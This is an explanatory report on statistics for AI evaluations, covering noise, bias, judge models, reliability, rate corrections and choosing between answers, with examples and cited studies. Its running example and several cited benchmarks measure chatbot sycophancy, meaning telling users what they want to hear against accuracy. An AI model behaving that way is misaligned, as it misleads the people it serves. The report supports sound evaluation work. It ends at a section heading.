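# Scoring single outputs and broad classes of behaviour in noisy evaluations of AI systems

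## What is scored when an AI system is evaluated, and where does the noise come from?

To evaluate an AI system, someone gives it a set of prompts, collects its outputs and turns them into scores. Some evaluations measure ability, such as answering exam questions or writing code. Others measure behaviour, such as whether the system refuses dangerous requests or flatters its users. Developers, governments and independent testers use the scores to choose between models, decide whether a model is fit for release and catch individual bad answers.

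In this report, a prompt is one test question, request or scenario. An output is the response, or the full transcript, that a system produces for one prompt. The system is the model together with its version, instructions, tools and sampling settings, which control how random its choice of words is. The judge is the person or model that scores the outputs, now often another language model.

### One test, three levels of verdict

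Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The company writes 100 scenarios. In one, a user plans to put all his savings into a friend's restaurant and asks for help with his resignation letter. The chatbot answers each scenario once, and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 (no sycophancy) to 10 (extreme sycophancy). The company counts a score of 7 or more as a failure. The chatbot and its scores are invented, but *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) also used 100 transcripts per test suite, a ten-point scale and a cut-off at 7.

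Suppose the restaurant transcript scores 8, and 20 of the 100 transcripts reach the cut-off of 7. The evaluator can give a verdict on one output ("That answer was sycophantic") or on a behaviour class ("The chatbot is sycophantic in about a fifth of such scenarios"). A behaviour class is a set of outputs or scenarios that the evaluator treats as showing the same kind of conduct. The 20% is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts whose score reaches the cut-off. A verdict on the whole system, for example that it is safer than another chatbot or fit for release, combines sycophancy with other classes such as deception or help with crime. A broader verdict averages over more outputs, which removes some errors, but the evaluator also has to decide what belongs together and how much each part counts.

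### From the prompt to the leaderboard

The company's 100 scenarios are a sample of the scenarios it could have written. Another 100, equally good, might have contained fewer bad investments and produced a different elicitation rate. This is prompt-sampling noise, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls data noise. Whether it matters depends on what the company wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, treats this question formally. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). The company has prompt-sampling noise if it cares about next month's customers, but not if it cares only about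 these 100 scenarios.

The wording of a scenario can vary too. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how far a model's expressed confidence in a claim moves with the user's apparent belief. A score of 20 means that the model's confidence moves about a fifth as far as the user's apparent belief does. Two language models wrote the test prompts, which covered 349 propositions. On conversational prompts, all 18 tested models scored 8 to 22 points higher with one writer's prompts than with the other's. These differences are large, given that the flagship models' scores ranged from 1 to 28.

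The answer itself also varies. A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce a blunt warning on one run and warm encouragement on the next. This is answer noise, which Wang calls prediction noise. In creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) traced about 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in the quantity of output to differences within the same model. With one answer per scenario, the company cannot tell how large this share is for its chatbot.

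A judge model may give the same transcript an 8 on one run and a 7 on the next, and scores usually differ more between different judge models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran its judge ten times on the same samples and found an average standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05, depending on the metric. Across three different judges, it was 0.10 to 0.22.

The judge's instructions also affect its scores. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges and found that, on all four tasks, they agreed with themselves less when instructions were reworded than when identical instructions were repeated. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) found that rewording could reverse the majority verdict of 20 trials, though it tested this on only ten questions. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the sampling temperature moved one judge's results by at most 0.6 percentage points, while changing the prompt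 structure moved results by more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and tested model. The size of the prompt effect, and sometimes its direction, depended on the pairing.

The rating scale limits what a judge can express. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges assess political ideology in model responses, once by rating them from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between two responses. Differences between items within a category made up 72% of the variance in the ratings but only 13% in the forced choices. The two set-ups also posed the question differently, so the scale is not the only possible cause. Scoring a conversation of several turns also requires deciding how the turns determine the score. *FIGS* (2026) scores sycophancy from 1 to 4 by the worst turn, with no credit for later hedging, and counts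 a 2 as a failure.

The aggregation rule comes last and turns many scores into one number or one ranking. A chatbot that scores 6 on every scenario has a poor average but a perfect elicitation rate.

No one source of variation is always the largest. Messing ran 141 safety prompts through three judges, five wordings of the judge's instructions, three temperature settings and eight repetitions. Disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for 44% of the variance, the largest share. Wording accounted for 4%, probably an underestimate, since a language model wrote the variants as close paraphrases. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) also found that the choice of judge explained about seven times as much variance as the prompting strategy, but the judge's share was 44% in summarization and under 1% in machine translation. Messing's tentative reading is that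 judges matter least where answers are checkable and most where the concept is ambiguous, which sycophancy clearly is.

### Noise and bias

Noise is variation between repetitions that shrinks when the evaluator averages enough of them. Bias shifts scores in the same direction each time, so averaging doesn't remove it. For example, a judge is noisy if it gives the restaurant transcript 8, then 7, then 9. Adding a point to every polite answer is a bias, and the extra point remains whether the judge scores 100 transcripts or 10,000.

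Both occur in practice. On one metric in *MÖVE*, one judge gave the same outputs an average score of 0.898 and another gave them 0.823, and the gap persisted across samples. Botas and colleagues found an offset that always ran in the same direction but varied in size. On prompts that assign a task, one of their two judges, used alone, scored every model higher than the other did, by 6 to 34 points.

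Bias matters more as a test gets larger, because the noise around it shrinks. *CyclicJudge* (2026) shows this for MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks. Differences between scenarios were the largest source of variance in a single observation, but fixed offsets between judges made up more than 94% of the variance in the overall benchmark result, because averaging over scenarios had reduced the other sources. When Messing simulated error bars that ignore such offsets, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 42% of the time in small tests and 7% in large ones.

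Asking the same judge again helps only a little, since it tends to repeat its mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took majority votes from repeated runs of a small model that was right 46.3% of the time on deliberately difficult comparisons. Three votes raised this to 47.5% and five to 48.2%. Combining different judges can help more, because part of one judge's offset may cancel another's. But as Messing points out, averaging does not remove a bias that all the judges share.

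### The law of total variance

Variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean. The law of total variance splits it into two parts: total variance equals the variance between prompts plus the average variance within a prompt. In symbols, with S for the score and x for the prompt:

Var(S) = Var[E(S | x)] + E[Var(S | x)]

E(S | x) is the mean score over all answers to prompt x, and Var(S | x) is the variance of those scores. The table has four invented scenarios with two answers each, and we treat the eight scores as the complete record.

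| Scenario | Two scores | Mean | Variance within the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay feedback | 1, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Medical worry | 4, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Restaurant investment | 5, 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Family quarrel | 6, 8 | 7 | 1 |

The overall mean is 5. The four scenario means differ from it by 3, 1, 2 and 2 points, so the variance between prompts is (9 + 1 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 4.5. The average variance within a prompt is (1 + 0 + 4 + 1) / 4 = 1.5. The total variance is 6, the same as the variance computed directly from the eight scores. In a real test, two answers are too few to estimate a scenario's mean precisely, and Wang derives estimators that account for this.

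Collecting more answers to the same four scenarios would average out the variance within scenarios (1.5) but not the variance between them (4.5). Adding scenarios would reduce the effect of both. If the judge's scores also vary between runs, that variation is included in the 1.5, and the evaluator can separate it only by scoring the same answer several times. A constant offset doesn't affect either part, because adding one point to all eight scores raises the mean from 5 to 6 but leaves the variance at 6.

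Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much of their variance comes from repeated answers to the same question and how much from differences between questions. A set of models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on spotting invalid logical arguments. According to NIST, the models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another.

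### Five measures of a score's quality

The standard error is the typical distance between an average and the value that an unlimited number of repetitions would give. For independent scores, it is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) divided by the square root of the number of scores. With a variance of 6 and 100 scenarios answered once each, the standard error is √6 / √100, or about 0.24 points. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. The standard deviation of each count is 5, so a lead of two questions is weak evidence that the second model is better.

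Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the things scored. If the company uses its eight scores to find which scenarios bring out sycophancy, the reliability of a single score is 4.5 / 6, or 0.75. That figure doesn't apply if the company wants to compare chatbots, because the real differences are then those between chatbots. Reliability can be much lower. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), several language models scored the same calls on a range of qualities. Differences between the calls accounted for only 34% of the variance on average, though for sentiment they accounted for 74%.

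Validity is the degree to which an evaluation measures the concept it claims to measure, a definition that follows the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). Correlation with human judgement is one piece of evidence for validity. The judges that Botas and colleagues used to assess a model's confidence from its text correlated at 0.77 with the consensus of human raters. High reliability does not establish validity. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), the six items of a rating scale agreed closely with one another for all ten judge models (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of such agreement, was above 0.92), but all six could still measure the wrong concept. Sycophancy also has no settled definition. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three sycophancy benchmarks: one counts correct answers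 abandoned under pressure, another counts agreement with a user's opinions, and the third counts excessive protection of a user's self-image. A model could do well on one and badly on another without any measurement error.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. It is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on the long-term memory of language models, an automated judge and human annotators agreed on 78% of 50 pass-or-fail verdicts about sycophancy, for a kappa of 0.54. Two judges in the *Pander Score* study agreed on 98.4% of verdicts about whether a prompt contained new evidence, but their kappa was only 0.28. Both said no almost every time, so chance alone would have produced about 98% agreement.

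Kendall's tau compares two rankings. It is the number of pairs that both rankings place in the same order, minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four chatbots form six pairs, so if one pair is reversed, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. When Botas and colleagues ranked their 18 models using only one writer's conversational prompts at a time, tau with the full ranking was 0.96 and 0.87, equivalent to about 3 and 10 reversed pairs out of 153.

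### Why the level matters

A company that withholds every answer scoring 7 or more needs each score to be right, because averaging does not help a customer whose good answer is blocked. The published rates in *PersistBench* imply that the human annotators called 31 of the 50 answers failures. The judge caught 25 of these, missed 6, and flagged 5 answers that the humans had accepted. Which mistake is worse depends on the use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of a hiring tool, where one employer may want to avoid missing strong candidates and another may want to keep out weak ones.

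The same 50 verdicts are much more accurate when used to estimate a failure rate. The judge counted 30 failures (60%) and the humans counted 31 (62%), because the judge's misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. They cancelled out because failures were common. When nearly every answer is acceptable, the judge has few failures to miss, so most of its false alarms are not offset and they inflate the failure rate.

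Choosing between two models depends on the difference between their scores, so an error that shifts both scores equally does not affect the choice. The two judges in *Pander Score* differed by anywhere from 6 to 34 points, but this changed the order only of models that were statistically tied. The choice becomes unreliable when a bias favours one model or when the noise is large compared with the difference between the scores.

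Certifying that a system fails less than 1% of the time is harder because the absolute failure rate matters, and a constant bias in the scores doesn't cancel out as it can when two systems are compared. A judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 50 will report a failure rate of about 2% for a flawless chatbot. Even with a perfect judge, a chatbot that fails 3% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of getting through 100 independently drawn scenarios without failing, so a run with no failures on the company's test would not support the 1% claim.

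## When can the score of a single output be trusted?

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, treats an observed score X as T + E. T is the true score, the average that the same output would get over an unlimited number of judgements, and E is the noise in one particular judgement. T includes any bias that every judgement shares, such as an extra point for politeness, so a "true" score can still be biased.

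When a verdict concerns a single output, such as the transcript a customer received, its accuracy depends only on whether the judge scored that output properly. Answer noise, the variation in what the system might have answered, is not a source of error in this case.

### The standard error of measurement

If the noise is unrelated to the true scores, the variance of the observed scores is Var(T) + Var(E). Reliability is the share due to T, so the noise accounts for the rest. Its standard deviation is the standard error of measurement:

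standard error of measurement = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

In a hypothetical suite of transcripts with a mean sycophancy score of 3, a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.6, the standard error of measurement is 2 × √(1 − 0.6), or about 1.3 points. If the noise is normally distributed, about a third of judgements differ from the transcript's true score by more than that.

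Suppose one transcript scores 8. Its true score is probably lower, because true scores of 8 are much rarer in this suite than observed scores of 8. An estimate of 8, give or take 1.3, would therefore be too high. If true scores and noise both follow bell curves, about 6 transcripts in 1,000 get an observed score of 8 or more, but fewer than 1 in 1,000 has a true score that high. Most of the 8s are milder transcripts that were judged too harshly. If the company scored them again, their average would fall, an effect called regression to the mean.

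The best straight-line estimate of the true score allows for it:

estimated true score = mean + reliability × (observed score − mean)

The slope of such a line is the covariance of T and X divided by the variance of X. Since the noise is unrelated to T, the covariance equals Var(T), and the slope is Var(T) / Var(X), which is the reliability. For the transcript that scored 8, the estimate is 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 6. The company's cut-off of 7 therefore flags a transcript whose true score is probably below 7.

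The estimate's error has a standard deviation of 2 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.98. The table uses this figure to give the chance that a transcript's true score reaches the cut-off. The last column assumes that the same score is the average of three judgements with independent noise.

| Observed score | Estimated true score | Chance that the true score is 7 or more | The same chance after three judgements |
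|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.8 | 1% | 1% |
| 7 | 5.4 | 5% | 14% |
| 8 | 6.0 | 15% | 55% |
| 9 | 6.6 | 34% | 92% |
| 10 | 7.2 | 58% | over 99% |

In this suite, a single low score is enough to rule out a problem in a transcript, but even after a 10, the odds that there is one are only close to even. Real scores on a ten-point scale don't follow a bell curve exactly, so the percentages are approximate, but the asymmetry will appear wherever high scores are rare and judges are noisy.

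The estimate also depends on which group's mean is used. If the transcript came from a set of investment scenarios with a mean of 6, the same formula would pull its score towards 6 instead of 3. Someone has to decide which outputs count as comparable, and they can't do that from the scores alone.

### What repeated judging repairs

The last column of the table rests on the Spearman-Brown formula, which gives the reliability of an average. Suppose k judgements of an output share the same true score and have independent noise of equal size. Averaging leaves Var(T) as it was and divides the noise variance by k, so the reliability of the average is

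Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E) / k)

Write r for the reliability of one judgement and set the total variance of a single score to 1. Then Var(T) = r and Var(E) = 1 − r. Multiplying top and bottom by k gives

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.6, three judgements reach 1.8 / 2.2, or 0.82, and nine reach 0.93.

Human coders provide a check on the formula. In the propaganda part of his study, Messing had nine people code the same items. Individual coders agreed only weakly, with an alpha of 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. (This alpha describes single coders, whereas Cronbach's alpha, used in the previous section, describes a whole set of ratings.) For the nine together, the formula predicts a reliability of 9 × 0.38 / (1 + 8 × 0.38) = 3.42 / 4.04, or 0.85, which matches the figure Messing reports for the composite. So a panel can score an item dependably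 even when no single member can, but each added coder helps less, and reaching 0.90 would take about 15 coders in total.

The formula counts anything that every judgement shares as true score, so scores can be highly reliable and still wrong. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen each score 996 students' answers to science questions three times, on a scale from 0 to 4. Reliability was 0.935 to 0.977 for one run and 0.977 to 0.992 for the average of three, close to the maximum of 1. Zhao and Li then counted an average of 3 or more as a pass and compared the verdicts with the dataset's official labels. The three models' verdicts matched the labels on 83.0% to 84.5% of the answers.

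That is less impressive than it sounds, because the published rates imply that only about a quarter of the answers were correct, so a judge that failed every student would have been right about 75% of the time. Averaging all nine runs of the three models gave 84.3%, no better than GPT alone. Part of the problem was that Qianwen marked too severely for the pass mark. It gave officially correct answers an average of 2.92, just under the mark, and failed half of them, so more runs of Qianwen would mostly fail the same students again.

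*LLM judges on trial*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists other errors that behave this way. Some studies suggest that judge models favour outputs from their own model family, longer outputs, and outputs with a particular style or certain keywords. The institute concludes that evaluators need to test a judge on the task at hand before relying on it.

### Messing's audit of 50 items

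Messing also measured how much a single verdict depends on the judging setup. He ran 50 items through 45 judging configurations and checked the verdicts against human labels. Accuracy ranged from 66% to 84%, with a mean of 77.7%, so an evaluator who picked one configuration without testing it could have got anywhere from 33 to 42 items right.

Averaging across all 45 configurations gave the correct result on 40 of the 50 items (80%), about one more than the typical configuration. Averaging mainly protects the evaluator against choosing a bad configuration. The best configuration did beat the average, but nobody could have identified it without the labels, and its result was probably partly due to luck, since it was the best of 45 on only 50 items.

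The audit also found that disagreement between configurations is a warning sign, and measuring it requires no labels. The more an item's verdicts varied between configurations, the less accurate they were, with a correlation of −0.68 (interval from −0.80 to −0.51). If the verdicts are yes or no, part of this correlation follows from arithmetic, because an item that splits the configurations evenly must have an accuracy of about 50%. The correlation is still useful because it means that unanimous verdicts were mostly correct. But it is well short of −1, which could happen if the configurations sometimes agreed on a wrong answer.

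Disagreement is also concentrated in particular kinds of output. In Messing's safety test, 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and the variance came mainly from the remaining borderline cases. When the same judge repeated its verdict under the same settings, the variance was 0.001 for specialized advice and 0.033 for sex crimes. A single reliability figure for the whole test would therefore be too low for some verdicts and too high for others.

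Newer judges do not necessarily agree with each other more. In a side analysis of 24 safety items, Messing compared three sets of three judges. Disagreement about particular items made up 23.8% of the variance for a mixed set that included GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 60.6% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. With so few items the exact shares mean little, but they give no reason to drop a second judge when the first is a stronger model.

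### Estimating the risk of one verdict without labels

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, turn such warning signs into a risk score for each verdict. In their set-up, a panel of 5 to 17 judge models chooses between two options, such as two candidate answers, and the majority decides. The method uses the probability that each judge model assigned to its verdict as well as the verdict itself. A statistical model fitted to these probabilities separates the panel's shared preference on an item from each judge's habits, and three signals follow:

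- Uncertainty is high when the panel's average preference is close to 50:50.
- Mismatch is high when a judge's confidence departs from what the other judges' responses would predict, or when the judge is itself unsure.
- Sensitivity is high when the probabilities move after the researchers swap the order of the answers or change the judging criteria.

Each signal becomes a percentile among other unlabelled items. With u, c and s for the three percentiles, expressed as fractions, the risk score is

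risk = 1 − [(1 − u) × (1 − c) × (1 − s)]^(1/3)

The panel voted three to two for the wrong answer on one item from LLMBar, a test of whether judges can recognise an answer that follows instructions. The three signals for that item were at percentiles of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754. None was extreme, but together they gave a risk of 0.79.

Ba and colleagues tested the score on five benchmarks, using the correct labels only to check the result. Given one wrong verdict and one right one, the score ranked the wrong one as riskier 70.2% of the time on average. The best of four simpler measures, which uses only how close the panel's average probability is to 50:50, did so 67.3% of the time. Majority verdicts were wrong about 27% of the time on average. In the half of the verdicts that the score rated least risky, the error rate was 14.7%, compared with 17.4% in the half chosen by the simpler measure.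 The score is useful for deciding what a human should read first, but the lowest-risk half is still not safe to accept unread, since about one in seven of those verdicts is wrong.

Errors are harder to detect when all the judges agree, because the vote count is the same whether they are right or wrong. In one item from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, every judge chose answer A, but the human had preferred B. Uncertainty and mismatch were unremarkable, but sensitivity was at the top of its range because swapping the order of the answers had exposed a preference that depended on the layout. The high sensitivity raised the risk to 0.967.

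To see whether this held more widely, Ba and colleagues compared only items on which the same judges had cast the same votes. The risk score still gave the wrong verdict a higher risk than the right one 69.3% of the time. The best simpler measure did so 62.1% of the time, and measures based on votes alone were bound to score 50% because the votes were identical. The evidence is weaker on the small benchmarks. Among LLMBar items on which the panel was confident, the risk score reached only 53.9%, close to chance.

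A bias that all the judges share, and that stays the same through every change of order and criteria, would barely show up in any of the three signals. Ba and colleagues therefore warn against treating a low score as a guarantee of correctness, particularly when judges share systematic errors.

### Rare failures and false alarms

When the verdict is yes or no, the base rate (the share of outputs that really have the fault) takes the place of the mean score. A judge's sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity.

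Suppose that 0.1% of a chatbot's outputs help with a crime, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 outputs there are 100 real cases, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900 outputs, which is 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged outputs, or about 8%, are real cases, even though the judge classifies about 99% of all outputs correctly.

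Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly help, because it would add only ten real cases to flagged outputs that include 999 false alarms. Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would help far more, since nearly half of the flagged outputs would then be real cases.

A second judge can have a similar effect if its mistakes are independent of the first judge's. With the same error rates, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real cases and about 10 of the 999 false alarms, so 89% of the outputs that both judges flag would be real cases. If the same innocent phrases mislead both judges, the second will confirm many more of the false alarms and add little information.

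A pass, by contrast, is rarely wrong. Of the 98,911 outputs the judge passes, 10 are harmful, or about 1 in 10,000. That rate is low largely because harmful outputs are rare to begin with, since an output picked at random would be harmless 999 times in 1,000.

### Correcting the overall rate

The judge in this example flags 1.089% of outputs when the true rate is 0.1%. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests. The derivation, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for judge models, starts from the fact that flagged outputs are either real cases caught or good outputs wrongly flagged:

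flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1%. The correction recovers the true rate exactly, but only because the example assumes the judge's error rates are known.

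It cannot correct single verdicts, because the only information it uses about the new outputs is the number of flags. It shows that about 100 of the 100,000 outputs are real cases, but not which ones. Without other information, each flagged output still has an 8% chance of being a real case.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an even clearer example, in which a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. The judge's raw count is too high when the tested model's true accuracy is below 75%, and too low when it is above 75%. At exactly 75%, the judge wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects, so the raw count is right. But 15% of its verdicts on single outputs are still wrong, because the mistakes cancel only in the total, as they did in *PersistBench*.

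The correction also needs good estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from outputs that humans have labelled. When failures are rare, these estimates require many labels. If the specificity in the crime example were 98.9% and the company believed it to be 99%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, double the true rate. To estimate a false-positive rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, the company would need about 9,900 labelled good outputs. Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty from the labelled sample in the error bars. In one of their examples, where the judge accepts 30% of the answers, getting an interval narrower than 10 percentage points takes about 200 labelled outputs, however large the test is.

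Correcting a rate for the judge's errors can give an impossible result when there are too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. On films, the study had only three labelled recommendations that were outside the catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments made a similar point. The model's specificity was 96.8%, so it would flag 3.2% of pairs even if none were similar. The study therefore set the corrected rate to zero whenever the flagged rate was below 3.2%. It also had to assume that error rates measured on 164 pairs held for all 65,704.

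A judge that misses most defects causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that evaluated automated customer-transaction agents and caught about 20% of the known kinds of defect. If such a judge flags one conversation turn in ten, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the assumed error rates, and the study presents this range as an order-of-magnitude estimate. On one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, and no correction can recover a rate from that, because zero flags are compatible with many numbers of missed defects.

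The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is known as Youden's J and measures how informative a verdict is. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad outputs equally often. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error in the other figures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports J for the judge model Mistral Large, which graded answers to exam questions. For answers by Gemma 3, J was 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology, and the interval for biology included zero. For biology answers by another model, Qwen 2.5, J was 0.38.

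The same judge's verdict can be informative for a mathematics answer but almost uninformative for a biology answer. Error rates measured on one model's outputs also may not hold for another's. In one biology case, Fiedler found that applying the same error rates to two models led to a confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse.

### When one score is enough

A single score is most trustworthy when someone can check the output without a judge's opinion, as with a multiple-choice answer that has a key or a calculation with a known result. Judging then adds almost no noise, and one score settles whether that answer was right, provided the key is right. Evaluators can rarely check for sycophancy this way, but they can sometimes get closer by asking a narrower question, such as whether the chatbot withdrew a correct statement after the user objected.

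A score that depends on judgement should still be far from the cut-off after adjusting for regression to the mean. In the invented suite, a single score of 2 easily meets this standard, as would three independent judgements that average 9, but a single 8 does not. A company can save effort by accepting clearly low scores after one judgement and using repeated judgements and human reviewers for the rest.

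Both calculations assume that the company has measured its judge's errors on similar outputs. The company can measure the judge's noise by repeating the judgement, but it needs human labels or another outside standard to measure the judge's bias, which is why the developers of *Bloom* compared their judge's scores with human ones. If the company has labelled mathematics answers and wants to score a biology answer, Fiedler's figures suggest that it should collect new labels. Choosing the better of two answers may be easier than scoring either one, but a forced choice has its own biases, as the Chatbot Arena item showed.

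How certain a verdict must be depends on what action follows from it. In the crime example, a flag is right 8% of the time, with about 11 false alarms for each real case. Acting on a flag is worthwhile only if ignoring a real case would do more than 11 times as much harm as acting on a false alarm. Reading a transcript takes a few minutes, so the company could reasonably send all 1,089 flagged outputs to a reviewer. If it instead closed the customer's account after each flag, and each output belonged to a different customer, 999 innocent customers would lose their accounts.

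## When can two answers to the same prompt be put in the right order?

Many uses of a judge don't need an exact score. A company may generate several answers to a customer's question and send the best one, or check whether a new version of its chatbot handles the restaurant scenario better than the old one. In both cases it only needs to know which answer is better. A bias that affects both answers equally doesn't change their order, but noise can. The difference between two scores contains the noise of both, so it is noisier than either score alone.

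### The gap and the noise

Suppose answer A is truly better than answer B by d points, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ. The variances of independent errors add up, so the observed difference has a mean of d and a variance of 2σ². The judge gets the order right if the observed difference is above zero, which has the probability

P(correct order) = Φ(d / (σ√2))

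Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of the point z standard deviations above its mean. In an invented example with a gap of 0.5 points and a σ of 1, the probability of getting the order right is Φ(0.35), or 64%, not much better than a coin toss. Averaging k judgements of each answer divides σ by √k, which is also the basis of the Spearman-Brown formula. The table shows the effect of averaging for three gaps. In the last column, the gap is 0.5 but the judge also adds 0.8 points to the worse answer, for instance because it is longer.

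| Judgements per answer | Gap 0.25 | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1 | Gap 0.5, with a bias of 0.8 towards the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 64% | 76% | 42% |
| 4 | 64% | 76% | 92% | 34% |
| 16 | 76% | 92% | over 99% | 20% |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of judgements needed for the same certainty. With a gap of 0.5, reaching 90% certainty takes 14 judgements of each answer. In the last column, bias has turned a gap of 0.5 in favour of the better answer into a gap of 0.3 in favour of the worse one, so averaging more judgements makes the wrong order more likely.

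Under this formula, noise alone can't push the probability below 50%. If a judge orders pairs correctly less than half the time over many pairs, it is making a systematic error. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*. They had a model answer 15,336 reasoning questions many times each, and a judge model then ranked the explanations without labels showing which had led to correct answers. On questions that the first model rarely got right, the judge ranked a correct explanation above a wrong one less than half the time. Its accuracy rose steeply as correct answers became more common, and was halfway between chance and its ceiling on questions where about 15% of attempts were correct.

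The pattern remained when every set contained two correct explanations and six wrong ones, so the judge wasn't simply responding to the proportion of correct explanations. According to Ji and colleagues, questions that few attempts solve also tend to produce wrong explanations that are hard to tell from right ones. This makes a judge less useful for finding rare correct answers, which is where a company would most want to use one.

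### Why a good correlation can hide poor choices

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with trusted reference scores across a whole dataset. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested whether this check predicts how well the judge chooses between answers to one prompt. The data came from 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring answer won, with ties broken at random. Landesberg measured success by recovery:

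recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

All three terms are averages of the reference scores. Recovery is 100% if the judge always picks the best answer and 0% if it does no better than chance. In one of Landesberg's examples, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the pick is random and has an average quality of about 0.74, so recovery is 0%.

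The correlation between judge and reference was 0.47 overall, which many teams would accept, but only 0.27 within prompts. Recovery was 21.0%. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

An invented example with two answers per prompt shows how the overall figure can mislead.

| Prompt | Reference scores for A and B | Judge's scores for A and B |
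|---|---|---|
| Tax question | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Travel plan | 5, 6 | 6, 5 |
| Thank-you note | 8, 9 | 9, 8 |

The judge gets all three pairs the wrong way round, yet its scores correlate with the reference at 0.92. Both sets of scores are low for the tax question and high for the thank-you note, and that agreement swamps the disagreement within each pair. The law of total variance has a counterpart for covariance (the average product of two scores' distances from their means) that separates the two parts. With S for the judge's score, O for the reference score and x for the prompt:

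Cov(S, O) = Cov(E[S | x], E[O | x]) + E[Cov(S, O | x)]

The first term measures agreement about prompts, and the second measures agreement about answers to the same prompt. In the example they are 6 and −0.25, which add up to 5.75. Each set of scores has a variance of 6.25, so the correlation is 5.75 / 6.25, or 0.92. Only the second term matters for choosing among answers to a prompt, and it is negative here.

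In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. These shares imply that about 0.41 of the overall correlation of 0.47 came from agreement about prompts, and only 0.06 from agreement about answers to the same prompt. If the judge had given all four answers to each prompt their average score, the correlation would have been about 0.48, but every choice between those answers would have been random.

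Rescaling the scores doesn't help either. Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores to match the reference more closely without changing the order in which each judge ranked the answers. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed.

### How close the answers are

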